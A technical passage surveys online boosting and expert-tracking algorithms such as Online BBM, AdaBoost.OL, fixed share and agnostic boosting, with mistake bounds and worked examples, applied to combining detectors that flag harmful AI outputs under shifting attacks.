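Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that Online BBM is close to the best possible, by constructing weak learners that meet the condition but are as unhelpful as it allows. The labels are fair coin tosses, and each learner outputs the correct label with probability 1/2 + 2γ, independently of the others. The edge is 2γ rather than γ so that a learner still meets the condition when it is unlucky. No booster can do better with such learners than a plain majority vote.

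The error rate of that vote is of order exp(−8Nγ²), so the number of learners has to grow as (1/γ²) ln(1/ε), as in Online BBM. OSBoost's 1/(εγ²) is therefore far from optimal when ε is small. The exponent 8Nγ² is still 16 times the Nγ²/2 in Online BBM's upper bound, because the exponent depends on the square of the edge, and the constructed learners have an edge of 2γ while the proof for Online BBM uses γ/2. With γ = 0.1, roughly 30 of the constructed learners are enough for a 1% error rate, compared with 921 in the upper bound.

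The second lower bound concerns the number of examples. It uses weak learners that guess at random for the first S/(4γ) rounds and are right with probability 1/2 + 2γ after that. They still meet the condition, because guessing produces at most S/2 more mistakes than a learner with an edge of γ would be allowed, and the other half of S covers random variation in the number of mistakes.

During the first phase, the votes contain no information about the labels, so any booster is wrong about half the time. With γ = 0.1 and S = 50, the phase lasts 125 rounds and the booster makes about 62 mistakes. Those mistakes alone keep its error rate above 1% until it has seen more than 6,000 examples. In general, a booster needs on the order of S/(εγ) examples to reach error rate ε. Online BBM matches this up to logarithmic factors, provided S is at least of order 1/γ.

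### A total over the whole sequence

The theorem doesn't assume that inputs come from any distribution, fixed or changing, so its guarantee depends entirely on the weak-learning condition. Each learner must keep its edge over random guessing on the examples the booster passes to it. For later learners, these are mostly examples on which the earlier learners were split.

The theorem limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. In the example with S = 50, the booster may make up to 10,900 mistakes in a million outputs. If the last 10,000 outputs all came from a new attack, the booster could get all of them wrong and stay within the bound, as long as it had made few mistakes before.

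Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove a guarantee that applies to every stretch of the sequence. Their basic algorithm also uses one weak learner instead of many. In each round, it predicts the probability p that the label will be positive (harmful, for a detector). Once the label Y arrives, 1 for positive or 0 for negative, the algorithm gives the learner the error Y − p. It chooses each p so that, whichever label arrives, no rule in the class can build up much correlation with the errors.

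We now weight each round by the size of its error, |Y − p|. The rules do not correlate with the errors, so none has more than a tiny edge on this weighting. If the errors are large on average, the weighting is smooth, meaning spread over many rounds. But if some rule in the class has a real edge on every smooth weighting, this is impossible, so the errors must be small on average.

The number of rounds needed is of order 1/(γ²ε), ignoring logarithms, which matches the dependence on γ and ε in Online BBM. But here the edge is a property of the rules on the sequence that occurred, so the learner does not need an edge of its own. It must instead have low regret against every rule in the class, and that regret must shrink when the errors are small.

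Noarov and Roth cover every stretch at once by running multiple copies of the learner, the number of which grows with the logarithm of T. The guarantee is useful only for very long stretches. With an edge of 0.1, the basic theorem requires at least 160,000 rounds to guarantee an error of 1%. In a stream of ten million outputs, the version for stretches guarantees that error only on stretches of at least eight million outputs. These figures rely on worst-case constants and the algorithm may do much better, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an attack that lasts 10,000 outputs.

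The same argument also works in reverse. If the errors stay high, the error weights form a smooth weighting on which no rule in the class has a real edge. This proves that the weak-learning condition failed, and the weights indicate on which rounds. A company with such a record would know that it needed different rules, because it could not rely on more boosting of its current ones to help.

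## How are the votes weighted, and what does line search add?

Online BBM gives every learner an equal vote and requires the edge γ in advance. Both are awkward with real detectors, some of which are much better than others. Jung and colleagues point out that it is hard to find the largest edge a learner can keep against a given adversary. When edges differ, γ has to be set to the smallest one, which understates how good the better learners are. AdaBoost avoids both problems by measuring each classifier's error, but this is harder to do on a stream.

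### AdaBoost with running totals

Oza and Russell (2001), in *Online Bagging and Boosting*, replaced AdaBoost's error on the whole training set with an error measured so far. Each learner has two running totals, one for the weight of the examples it got right and one for the weight of those it got wrong. When a labelled example arrives, the algorithm does the following:

1. It gives the example a weight of λ = 1.
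2. It draws a whole number k at random from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and trains the first learner on the example k times.
3. It checks whether that learner now labels the example correctly and adds λ to the matching total. The learner's error, ε, is the "wrong" total divided by the sum of the two.
4. It multiplies λ by 1/(2ε) if the learner was wrong or by 1/(2(1 − ε)) if it was right, and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the next learner.

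Each learner's vote has a weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε). This is twice AdaBoost's coefficient, but doubling every weight doesn't change the result of the vote. For a given error, step 4 changes an example's weight by the same factors as AdaBoost does.

Early examples are a problem for online boosting because it weights them after little training. Oza, in a later paper also titled *Online Bagging and Boosting*, compares it with AdaBoost on a training set of 10,000 examples. AdaBoost trains its first classifier on all 10,000 before checking it on the tenth example, while the online version has trained on only ten. The two may give that example quite different weights, and the difference carries over to the later learners. Nikolaou, Mellor and colleagues (2020) note in *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning* that the order of the examples also matters.

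Oza proved that the difference disappears as the numbers of examples and learners grow, if the learners are naive Bayes classifiers (simple statistical models that turn out the same whether trained online or in batch). The experiments fit this. On a dataset with 84 training examples, batch boosting was right 84.6% of the time and online boosting 71.4%. On one with about 200,000, online boosting reached 94.0% and batch boosting 93.7%, compared with 76.3% for a single classifier. But when the learners were small neural networks, online boosting was never significantly better than one network trained online. The proof doesn't limit how many mistakes online boosting can make on a stream that an adversary chooses.

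The total vote is also a poor estimate of the probability that an output is harmful, which matters to a company that sets a threshold on the vote. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that Oza and Russell's method, like AdaBoost, distorts probabilities. The usual remedy is a second, small model that converts votes into probabilities, but on a stream each new batch of labelled examples can train either that model or the learners. Nikolaou and colleagues let an algorithm learn which of the two to train, and got better probabilities than with a fixed schedule.

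### AdaBoost.OL

Beygelzimer and colleagues designed AdaBoost.OL to measure the learners as it goes and still have a mistake bound. It gives each example a score, s, by adding each learner's vote weight, a, if the learner is right and subtracting it if the learner is wrong. A positive score means the weighted vote is right. The algorithm aims to keep the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), low. This loss is 0.69 at a score of zero, 0.13 at +2 and 2.13 at −2. For a badly misclassified example, it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score, whereas AdaBoost's loss grows exponentially.

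All vote weights start at zero. In round t:

1. The N learners vote. The algorithm forms N combined answers, the i-th of which is the weighted vote of the first i learners.
2. It picks one combined answer at random and announces it. Each has a probability proportional to e⁻ᴹ, where M is the number of mistakes it has made so far. This method of choosing is called Hedge.
3. The true label arrives. The algorithm sets s to zero and goes through the learners in order.
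4. It passes the example to learner i with probability 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the score from the earlier learners.
5. It adds a to s if learner i was right and subtracts a if it was wrong.
6. It moves a up if learner i was right and down if it was wrong, by (4/√t) × 1/(1 + eˢ), using the new s. If a leaves the range from −2 to 2, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest end.

Suppose the first learner has a vote weight of 0.5 in round 100. If it is right, its weight rises to 0.65 and the second learner trains on the example with probability 38%. If it is wrong, its weight falls to 0.25 and the second learner trains on the example with probability 62%.

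Step 6 is online gradient descent, a standard method that moves a number a little in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Step 2 is needed because the vote of all N learners may not be the best one. The proof shows only that at least one of the N combined answers is good, and Hedge finds it.

The proof follows the total logistic loss from one learner to the next. Suppose the vote of the first i − 1 learners makes M mistakes. Each of those examples has a score of zero or less, so learner i receives it with a weight of at least 1/2. Let γᵢ be the edge that learner i turns out to have on the weighted examples it receives. Adding its vote lowers the total loss by at least γᵢ²M, apart from a cost of at most 4√T for learning the vote weight. The total starts at T ln 2 and cannot fall below zero. If every combined answer made many mistakes, the reductions would add up to more than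 T ln 2, so at least one of them makes no more than about T ln 2/Σγᵢ². Hedge makes at most about twice as many mistakes as the best answer, which gives a bound of

2T/Σγᵢ² + Õ(N²/Σγᵢ²).

The algorithm doesn't need to know the edges beforehand, and they can differ between learners. Because the bound squares the edges, once the algorithm has given a reliably wrong learner a negative vote weight, that learner helps as much as a reliably right one. If 100 learners have an edge of 0.3 and another 900 have an edge of 0.02, the first term of the bound is 21% of T. Online BBM would have to assume an edge of 0.02 for all 1,000 learners, and the first term of its bound would be 82% of T.

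When the edges are equal, AdaBoost.OL needs far more learners. If every learner meets the weak-learning condition with edge γ, its bound is

8T/(γ²N) + Õ(N/γ² + S/γ).

The 2 becomes an 8 because sampling can halve the measured edge. For an edge of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the first term requires 80,000 learners, compared with 921 for Online BBM. The N/γ² term then allows 8 million more mistakes, or 1% of 800 million outputs, before counting the hidden factors. The bound is this weak because in its proof each learner subtracts from a fixed total, whereas in AdaBoost's proof each classifier multiplies the total by a factor below one. Beygelzimer and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can measure the edges itself and still need as few learners as Online BBM.

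### The 13-dataset test

In practice the difference was much smaller. Beygelzimer and colleagues compared the algorithms on 13 public datasets, using the default learner of the program Vowpal Wabbit as both the weak learner and the baseline. The table gives the average relative reduction in the baseline's error rate.

| Algorithm | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Online BBM | 5.14% |
| AdaBoost.OL | 2.57% |
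| OSBoost | 1.13% |

Online BBM was best or tied for best on 11 of the 13 datasets. Its largest improvement reduced the error rate from 22.95% to 19.23%, but on a census dataset the rate fell only from 4.71% to 4.69%. Gains this small are unsurprising because the baseline was already a strong learner. AdaBoost.OL usually beat OSBoost without needing γ as an input.

These results don't show how the algorithms handle an attack. Beygelzimer and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the test examples resembled the training examples. They also used the training data to choose the number of learners, the learning rate and, for the algorithms that need it, γ. A company could choose γ from last month's traffic in the same way, but a new attack might reduce the edge below the chosen value.

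### Line search

Batch boosting sets vote weights more directly. Once the weak learner returns a classifier, the booster looks for the vote weight that most reduces the total loss over the training set. This is a line search, because it varies one number and keeps everything else fixed. In the five-output example, detector A was right on 60% of the outputs' weight and wrong on 40%, so if its vote weight is a, the total exponential loss is 0.6e⁻ᵃ + 0.4eᵃ.

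| Vote weight of A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 1.023 | 1.308 |

The total loss is lowest at 0.203, the coefficient AdaBoost gave A in its first round, because AdaBoost's formula solves this search exactly. For losses without such a formula, a program can try a step, compute the total loss, and shorten the step until the loss has fallen enough.

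An online booster can't copy this procedure, because the total includes examples that have not arrived. Searching on the latest example alone doesn't work either, because no weight minimizes the loss. If the classifier was right about that example, a larger vote weight always reduces the loss. Starting from a score of zero, the exponential loss is 1 at a weight of 0, 0.37 at 1 and 0.007 at 5. If the classifier was wrong, a more negative weight always reduces it. If the weight is restricted to the range from −2 to 2, the search chooses 2 after every right answer and −2 after every wrong one, so a learner's vote depends entirely on its latest answer.

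AdaBoost.OL takes small steps instead of running a line search. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that its total logistic loss over T outputs is at most 4√T higher than with the best fixed vote weight in the range, which is the weight a line search over the whole stream would have found. The difference is at most 0.04 per output over 10,000 outputs and 0.004 over a million.

A booster can also choose vote weights by line search on the examples it has already seen. Oza and Russell's rule effectively does this by putting each weak learner's error so far into the formula that solves AdaBoost's line search. The resulting weights suit past examples, so they are useful as long as new examples resemble old ones.

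### Online GentleAdaBoost

*Online GentleAdaBoost* (Siu, 2023) proposes another way to bring line search to a stream. It starts from GentleBoost, a batch method that Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 2000. GentleBoost replaces the exact search with a Newton step, which approximates the loss by a parabola with the same slope and curvature and moves to the parabola's lowest point.

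For the exponential loss, the Newton step is the weighted average of the labels, where harmful counts as +1 and harmless as −1. If harmful inputs carry 60% of the weight in a group of similar inputs, the step is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, almost the same as the exact answer of 0.203. If they carry 99%, the Newton step is 0.98 and the exact answer is 2.30. The Newton step never exceeds 1, which is why the method is called "gentle".

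This limit removes the infinite step, but the Newton step on a single example is the label, +1 or −1, regardless of the current vote. Siu accepts that an online algorithm cannot compute the correct Newton step for each example and proposes a line search over Newton steps instead.

In batch GentleBoost, each learner outputs a number f, ideally between −1 and 1, and the final answer is the sign of the sum. After each learner, the algorithm multiplies an example's weight by e^(−yf), where y is the true label. The online version gives each new example a weight of 1 and passes it through the learners in order. Instead of e^(−yf), it multiplies the weight by either 1 + α or 1/(1 + α), where α is a number the user chooses in advance. The next table compares the batch rule with the online rule as printed, for α = 0.5.

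| Learner's answer | Batch factor | Printed online factor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | between 0.37 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | between 1 and 2.72 | 0.67 |

The printed rule is backwards. It lowers the weight of an example that a learner misclassified and raises the weight of one that it got right. An example's weight for the next learner would be 0.13 after five wrong answers in a row and 7.6 after five right ones. The learners would therefore concentrate on the easy examples, when boosting is meant to make them concentrate on the hard ones.

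This may be a misprint, since swapping the two cases would give a rough version of the batch rule, and the code behind the experiments may have them the right way round. The listing also includes a step that renormalises the weight after each learner, although according to the text the fixed multipliers make this unnecessary. With only one example, renormalising would always return its weight to 1, so the reweighting would have no effect.

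Even with the cases swapped, the method does not perform a line search. A line search computes the loss at different step sizes and picks a good one, whereas this algorithm never computes the loss and uses the same two multipliers throughout. The multipliers also change the weight of an example in training, not the weight of a learner's vote. Siu argues that line search converges when the steps are small enough, so any update in the right direction is sufficient. That argument applies to a fixed total loss that the algorithm can keep reducing, but on a stream the loss changes with every example. The report proves no bound on mistakes or regret.

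The experiments used Hoeffding trees, decision trees that grow as examples arrive. The table compares the accuracy of a single tree and two boosted versions.

| Dataset | Single Hoeffding tree | Online GentleAdaBoost | Oza and Russell's AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.642 | 0.617 | 0.678 |
| Elec2 | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.881 |
| Phishing | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| SMTP | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 |

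Siu concludes that the method measurably improves on the single tree, but says the claim needs more evidence. Only Elec2 clearly supports the claim, with a gain of 1.2 percentage points. On Bananas, boosting reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. On Phishing, the unrounded figures match 1,100 and 1,099 correct answers out of 1,249. Five of the methods in Siu's comparison have the same accuracy on SMTP, so this dataset hardly distinguishes them. Oza and Russell's older method did much better on the two datasets where the choice of method mattered.

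### When the best weights change

Even a perfect line search over the whole stream would find only the best fixed weights, which can be poor if the inputs shift. Suppose detector A errs on 10% of outputs and detector B on 50%. After 12,500 outputs a new attack appears, and the error rates swap for the next 12,500. Each detector makes 7,500 mistakes in total, while a system that used A before the change and B after it would make only 2,500. An algorithm with no regret against the best fixed detector could therefore still make three times as many mistakes as the system that switched.

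Hedge would do badly here. By the time of the change, B has made 5,000 more mistakes than A, so its weight is practically zero. B needs another 12,500 outputs to catch up, whatever the learning rate. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) describes this as a structural limit of Hedge, in which a detector with a tiny weight recovers only gradually, even after it becomes the best.

AdaBoost.OL uses Hedge to choose among its combined answers, so it has the same problem. Its vote weights also become harder to change over time. A single example can change a weight by up to 0.4 in round 100, but by at most 0.004 in round one million. Oza and Russell's running totals can adapt even more slowly. If a learner errs on 10% of the first 100,000 examples and on 60% from then on, its vote keeps a positive weight for another 400,000 examples, assuming the examples have an average weight of 1.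 An updating detector may learn to recognise the new attack long before its vote regains its weight.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a small change to Hedge. Their method, fixed share, starts with equal weights that add up to 1, and in each round:

1. It picks a detector at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and announces its answer.
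2. When the label arrives, it multiplies the weight of every detector that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It takes a small fraction α of every detector's weight and divides the total equally among all the detectors.

Without step 3, this algorithm is Hedge. Step 3 keeps every detector's weight at or above α/N, which is 0.00002 for ten detectors and α = 0.0002. In the example above, with a learning rate of 0.14, B's weight would climb from that minimum to equal A's in about 190 outputs instead of 12,500.

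Fixed share's regret is called tracking regret, because its comparator is a schedule that may switch detectors. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give an explicit bound. Over T rounds with N detectors and m stretches between changes, fixed share makes at most

√((T/2) × (m ln N + T·h(m/T)))

more mistakes, on average over its random choices, than the best schedule with that many stretches. Here h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

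With ten detectors, 100,000 rounds and 20 changes, there are 21 stretches. The first term in the brackets is 21 × ln 10 = 48 and the second is 199, so the bound is √(50,000 × 247), or about 3,516 extra mistakes, which is 3.5% of the outputs. The first term accounts for not knowing which detector is best in each stretch, and the second for not knowing when the changes happen. The table compares this bound with the bound for a system that is given the exact times to restart Hedge.

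| Changes | Average stretch | Extra mistakes, fixed share | Extra mistakes, restarts at known times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,762 outputs | 3,516 | 1,555 |
| 200 | 498 outputs | 9,777 | 4,811 |
| 2,000 | 50 outputs | 26,847 | 15,178 |

Adding detectors raises the bound only slightly. With 1,000 detectors instead of ten, the bound for 20 changes of the best detector rises to 4,147. Frequent changes raise it much more. If the best detector changes every 50 outputs, the guarantee allows errors on an extra 27% of outputs.

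The bound is much smaller for a system that outputs probabilities and is scored by squared error. Herbster and Warmuth's original bound for such losses grows with k ln N + k ln(T/k), where k is the number of changes, rather than with the square root of T. A version in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) limits the extra squared error to about 119 in the same example, if the system combines the predictions suitably. The number of extra mistakes can be higher than 119, because a probability on the wrong side of one half has a squared error of at least 0.25. The total number of mistakes can therefore be up to four times the total squared error, which includes the best schedule's own error.

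Bousquet and Warmuth also adapted the method to cases where a detector that was once the best becomes the best again, as might happen if attackers reuse last year's jailbreaks. Their version shares weight with the detectors that did well in the past instead of equally with all of them. Its bound has a smaller term for identifying the new best detector after each change, but doubles the term for the timing of the changes. With ten detectors and about 5,000 outputs between changes, it therefore gives no better guarantee than ordinary fixed share.

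Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual stretches. If the user sets η and α for stretches of up to 10,000 outputs, a system with ten detectors makes at most about 250 more mistakes on any such stretch than the best single detector on that stretch. Noarov and Roth's boosting theorem needed stretches of millions of outputs, but it guaranteed a low error rate. Fixed share guarantees only that the system does nearly as well as its best detector, so if every detector misses the new attack, the system can miss it too.

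### How well tracking works

All these bounds require the user to choose η and α to suit the number of changes, which nobody knows in advance. On real data the choice may matter less than the theory suggests. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses fixed share to combine forecasts of how many hard drives of each model will fail. It scores forecasts by log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. The mixture ended about 3 units behind the best single forecaster without sharing, but with any sharing rate of at least 1/T it beat that forecaster by 394 to 420 units on quarterly forecasts and by 518 to 527 on yearly ones. Hard drives change over time, but they don't react to the forecasts as attackers might react to a detector.

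Hu trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to adjust fixed share after every round by setting how fast it learns, how much weight it shares and which forecasters receive that weight. With this method, each change adds −ln q to the bound instead of ln N, where q is the fraction of the shared weight that goes to the next favourite. With ten forecasters, this term falls from 2.3 to 0.7 if the next favourite gets half of the shared weight, but rises to 6.9 if it gets only a thousandth. The method had the lowest average regret on all seven kinds of changing artificial data in Hu's tests, and also did best on household electricity data. An attacker would have a reason to make the next favourite a forecaster to which the transformer gives little of the shared weight.

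Under gradual drift, the best weights may change a little in every round, so the rounds do not divide neatly into stretches with fixed best weights. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) shows how to adapt a method that handles occasional switches so that it follows a constantly moving comparator. The learner runs the existing method on modified losses and does not need to know how the comparator moves.

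*Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (Aberlé, Quinn and Saday, 2026) studies a setting closer to jailbreaks. One fixed rule labels every input correctly, but the distribution of inputs changes at times an adversary picks and does not announce. The learner considers every possible restart time and uses fixed share to move weight among them.

They prove two bounds for linear rules, such as linear probes, on d features with n stretches. An adversary can force about 0.32(dn + 1) mistakes if the sequence has at least dn + 1 outputs, and their learner makes at most 12(1 + ln T)(dn + 1) mistakes over T outputs. With ten features and 21 stretches, dn + 1 is 211, so the adversary can force about 67 mistakes. The upper bound is about 43,000 mistakes in ten million outputs, or 0.4%. In 100,000 outputs it is about 32,000, which is too high to be useful, and it grows in proportion to the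 number of features.

The theorem depends on the input distribution changing rarely. Between changes, the inputs must be drawn independently from one distribution. An attacker who rewords a prompt after every refusal may change the distribution each time. If an adversary can choose every input freely, no finite mistake bound exists for linear rules, even when one of those rules labels every input correctly.

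### Tracking and boosting together

Fixed share follows good detectors but does not combine weak ones into a stronger one. A majority vote of the 101 independent detectors described earlier errs on about 2% of outputs, although each detector errs on 40%. Fixed share picks one detector at a time, so it errs on about 40%, as does the best schedule of detectors it is compared with.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues extend their analysis to convex losses, including the logistic loss of a weighted vote. With this loss, fixed share can follow changing vote weights and benefit from detectors that make different mistakes. The guarantee then applies to the logistic loss instead of the number of mistakes, and it is relative to the best changing weighted vote of the system's detectors.

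Fixed share could also replace Hedge inside AdaBoost.OL. The system could then switch faster between its combined answers, but its vote weights would still move in ever smaller steps. The boosting proof would still show only that one combined answer is good over the whole stream, not that a good one exists after each change.

Tracking methods also need labels. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) notes that the original fixed share method assumes the outcome arrives right after each forecast, and it uses a variant that allows a delay.

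In practice, engineers often handle shifts by replacing learners as well as reweighting them. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) describes two ways of adapting Oza and Russell's boosting. ADWIN-Boosting monitors each learner's recent errors and, when it detects a change, resets the least accurate learner to its untrained state. BOLE changes the order in which the learners train on each example. It starts with the least accurate learner, then picks the most accurate remaining learner after a correct prediction and the least accurate remaining learner after an incorrect one. An example that many learners misclassify therefore gains weight quickly.

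A system that resets learners still needs them to differ from one another. Assis and colleagues found that trees that grow when they detect changes in their own errors tend to grow at the same moments, because their predictions are nearly identical early in a stream. They therefore let the trees also grow at regular intervals. On real data, the better of their two main designs beat ordinary Hoeffding trees in 75% of comparisons. The gains came mostly on problems with many classes, and the difference was close to zero on problems with two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

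Assis and colleagues tested five ensembles on 13 real and 24 artificial datasets, but none of the five is a boosting method. All are types of bagging or random forest, which train their learners on random samples of the examples or features. The team left out a streaming version of gradient boosting because it ran for a week on many datasets.

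## What is guaranteed when no available rule is nearly right?

Online BBM can push the error rate as close to zero as the user likes, provided its weak learners keep their edge. That is possible only if the labels are predictable. Suppose reviewers flip 10% of the labels at random. No algorithm can predict which ones, so every algorithm disagrees with at least about 10% of the labels, however many learners it combines. The theorem still holds, so with these labels the weak learners cannot have an edge on every sequence.

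It is easy to find a sequence on which weak learners lose their advantage over random guessing. If 100,000 of a million outputs have flipped labels, one such sequence consists of those outputs and a random 100,000 of the others. Each label in it is as likely to be wrong as right, so no learner can beat a coin toss. Boosters drift towards sequences like this because flipped labels are common among the examples that earlier learners got wrong.

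A sequence is realizable if some rule in a given class labels every example correctly. Raman and Tewari (2022), in *Online Agnostic Multiclass Boosting*, call this a very strong assumption in real life. Online BBM requires only that some weighted vote of the rules labels every example correctly, and agnostic methods require neither condition.

### How often people disagree about harm

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares new human labels with the original ones in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety detectors. The two sets agreed on 72.5% of the prompts. The new annotators judged 15.2% of all prompts harmful where the dataset had "safe", and 12.3% safe where it had "harmful". Changes from safe to harmful were more common for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for others (7.0%), so the original labels are less reliable on adversarial prompts, which matter most here.

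In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models also gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples from another safety dataset, BeaverTails. Human annotators probably disagree more, because earlier studies found them less consistent than language models on such tasks.

Some labels conflict because the detector reads only part of what was labelled. A prompt may get a harmful answer from one model and a harmless one from another. If the label describes the whole exchange, a detector that reads only prompts can receive the same input with opposite labels, and no rule gets both right. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that two people labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and the label of the prompt alone matched their labels for the whole pair only 57% to 61% of the time. The two people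 also disagreed with each other on at least 58 pairs, since one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

When two careful annotators differ on 10% of the items, an error rate of 1% is hard to believe. An accurate rule could still exist, because a company could adopt one reviewer's judgement as its standard, and a detector might learn that reviewer's habits.

### A weaker demand on the weak learner

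Brukhim, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Online Agnostic Boosting via Regret Minimization*, gave the first online boosting algorithm that works without a nearly perfect rule. They count gains instead of mistakes, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the total gain over T outputs is T minus twice the number of mistakes. An agnostic weak learner must satisfy, on average over its random choices,

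learner's gain ≥ γ × (gain of the best rule in the class) − R(T)

on every sequence, even one that an adaptive adversary chooses. R(T) is the learner's regret, which must grow more slowly than T.

Here, γ is the fraction of the best rule's gain that the learner must achieve, not the edge from the earlier sections. The table shows what γ = 0.1 requires, leaving out R(T).

| Best rule's error | Best rule's gain per 100 outputs | Learner's required gain | Learner's allowed error |
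|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 46% |
| 30% | 40 | 4 | 48% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If a perfect rule exists, a multiplier of 0.1 means the learner needs an edge of 0.05. Random labels no longer break the condition, because the learner then needs no edge at all.

Agnostic boosting also has a weaker goal, which is to do nearly as well as the best single rule in the class. The theorem therefore does not promise the improvement that a vote of varied detectors can bring. A company with ten frozen detectors doesn't need this booster, because over a million outputs Hedge would make at most about 1,070 more mistakes than the best of the ten. Agnostic boosting is for classes of rules so large that no practical algorithm can compete with the best rule directly, although a weak learner can achieve a fraction of that rule's gain.

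### Random labels instead of weights

The algorithm runs N copies of the weak learner. For each output:

1. The booster collects the votes, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, averages them and divides the average by γ to get z. It announces "harmful" if z is at least 1 and "harmless" if z is at most −1. In between, it announces "harmful" with probability (1 + z)/2.
2. The true label arrives. The booster sets a number p to 0 and goes through the learners in order.
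3. It passes the input to the next learner with a randomly chosen label, which is the true one with probability (1 + p)/2 and the opposite one otherwise.
4. It lowers p if that learner's vote was right and raises p if it was wrong, keeping p between −1 and 1. It then returns to step 3 for the next learner.

Step 4 uses an online convex optimizer, a method that repeatedly chooses a number and has low regret against the best fixed choice. Brukhim and colleagues use online gradient descent. The loss is p(v/γ − 1), where v is +1 for a right vote and −1 for a wrong one. With γ = 0.1, this is 9p after a right vote and −11p after a wrong one. The optimizer restarts with every output, so it learns across the learners within a single output rather than over time.

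With a step size of 0.02, chosen for illustration, one output might go as follows.

| Learner | Vote | p | Chance of training on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | wrong | 0.22 | 61% |
| 3 | right | 0.44 | 72% |
| 4 | wrong | 0.26 | 63% |
| 5 | right | 0.48 | 74% |

The label is always true at p = 1 and a coin toss at p = 0, where the learner gains nothing from it on average. Relabelling has the same average effect on a learner's gain as weighting the example by p, but every learner trains on every input. Reweighting would instead make the later learners train mostly on hard inputs.

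When many learners are right, p becomes negative and the next learners mostly train on the false label. A larger majority would not help the booster. With γ = 0.1, in step 1 the booster announces the majority's answer with certainty once 55% of the learners agree, and the updates in step 4 balance when 55% of the votes are right. If only 52% vote "harmful", z is 0.4 and the booster announces "harmful" with probability 70%. Raman and Tewari point out that with a smaller γ, fewer learners have to agree before the answer is certain.

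### The regret bound

Brukhim and colleagues prove that the booster's expected regret, measured in gain, is at most

R(T)/γ + O(T/(γ√N)).

The proof limits the optimizer's losses from both sides. Add up its losses over all the outputs and average them over the learners.

The weak-learning condition sets a lower bound on this figure. On the relabelled sequence, each learner's gain must be at least γ times the best rule's gain, minus R(T). Dividing by γ shows that the figure is at least −2 × (the best rule's mistakes) − R(T)/γ.

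The optimizer's own guarantee keeps the figure from being too high. For each output, some fixed p, either 0 or 1, would have made the average loss no more than −2 times the probability that the booster's random vote is wrong. The optimizer does almost as well as that p. Over all outputs, the figure is therefore at most −2 × (the booster's expected mistakes), plus T times the optimizer's average regret. Combining the two limits gives

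2 × (booster's mistakes) ≤ 2 × (best rule's mistakes) + R(T)/γ + T × (optimizer's average regret).

Gradient descent over N learners has average regret of order 1/(γ√N), which gives the second term of the bound. The written proof assumes an oblivious adversary, but a standard argument extends it to an adaptive one.

Suppose γ = 0.1, T is a million, and the weak learner's regret is √T = 1,000. The first term is then 10,000. The assumed regret is a reasonable order of magnitude because the best possible regret in agnostic online learning grows as √T, a known result that *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) restates. The table omits constant factors.

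| Learners | Second term | Both terms | Extra mistakes (half the regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 55,000 (5.5%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 (1.0%) |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 5,500 (0.55%) |

With 10,000 learners, the second term is T/10, and reducing it to √T takes 100 million learners. A standard analysis of gradient descent would give a second term about twice as large.

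The agnostic booster needs about 250,000 learners to get within one percentage point of the best rule, even if the weak learner's regret is negligible. If a perfect rule exists, the same multiplier corresponds to an edge of 0.05, and Online BBM reaches 1% error with about 3,700 learners. Its number of learners grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas the agnostic booster's grows with 1/ε². Brukhim and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could use fewer learners.

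### What low regret is worth

Suppose 500,000 of a million outputs are attacks, and the best rule in the class misses 30% of them but never flags a harmless output, so it makes 150,000 mistakes. A booster with no regret may make as many, and with a million learners the bound in the table allows 160,000. If all 160,000 are missed attacks, the booster misses 32% of the attacks. More learners would reduce the extra 10,000 mistakes, but only a better class of rules can reduce the other 150,000.

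As with fixed share, the guarantee does not help with an attack that every rule misses. It also measures performance against a single fixed rule, which is a lower standard than tracking regret, which uses schedules that switch between rules.

Low regret is more useful when the best rule seems inaccurate because the labels are wrong. If reviewers flip each label independently with probability 10%, a rule that is truly wrong on a share e of the outputs disagrees with the labels on 0.1 + 0.8e of them. A perfect rule then appears to be wrong 10% of the time, but the ranking of the rules stays the same. If a booster makes 10,000 more mistakes than the best rule when judged by the flipped labels, it makes at most 10,000/0.8 = 12,500 more real mistakes on average.

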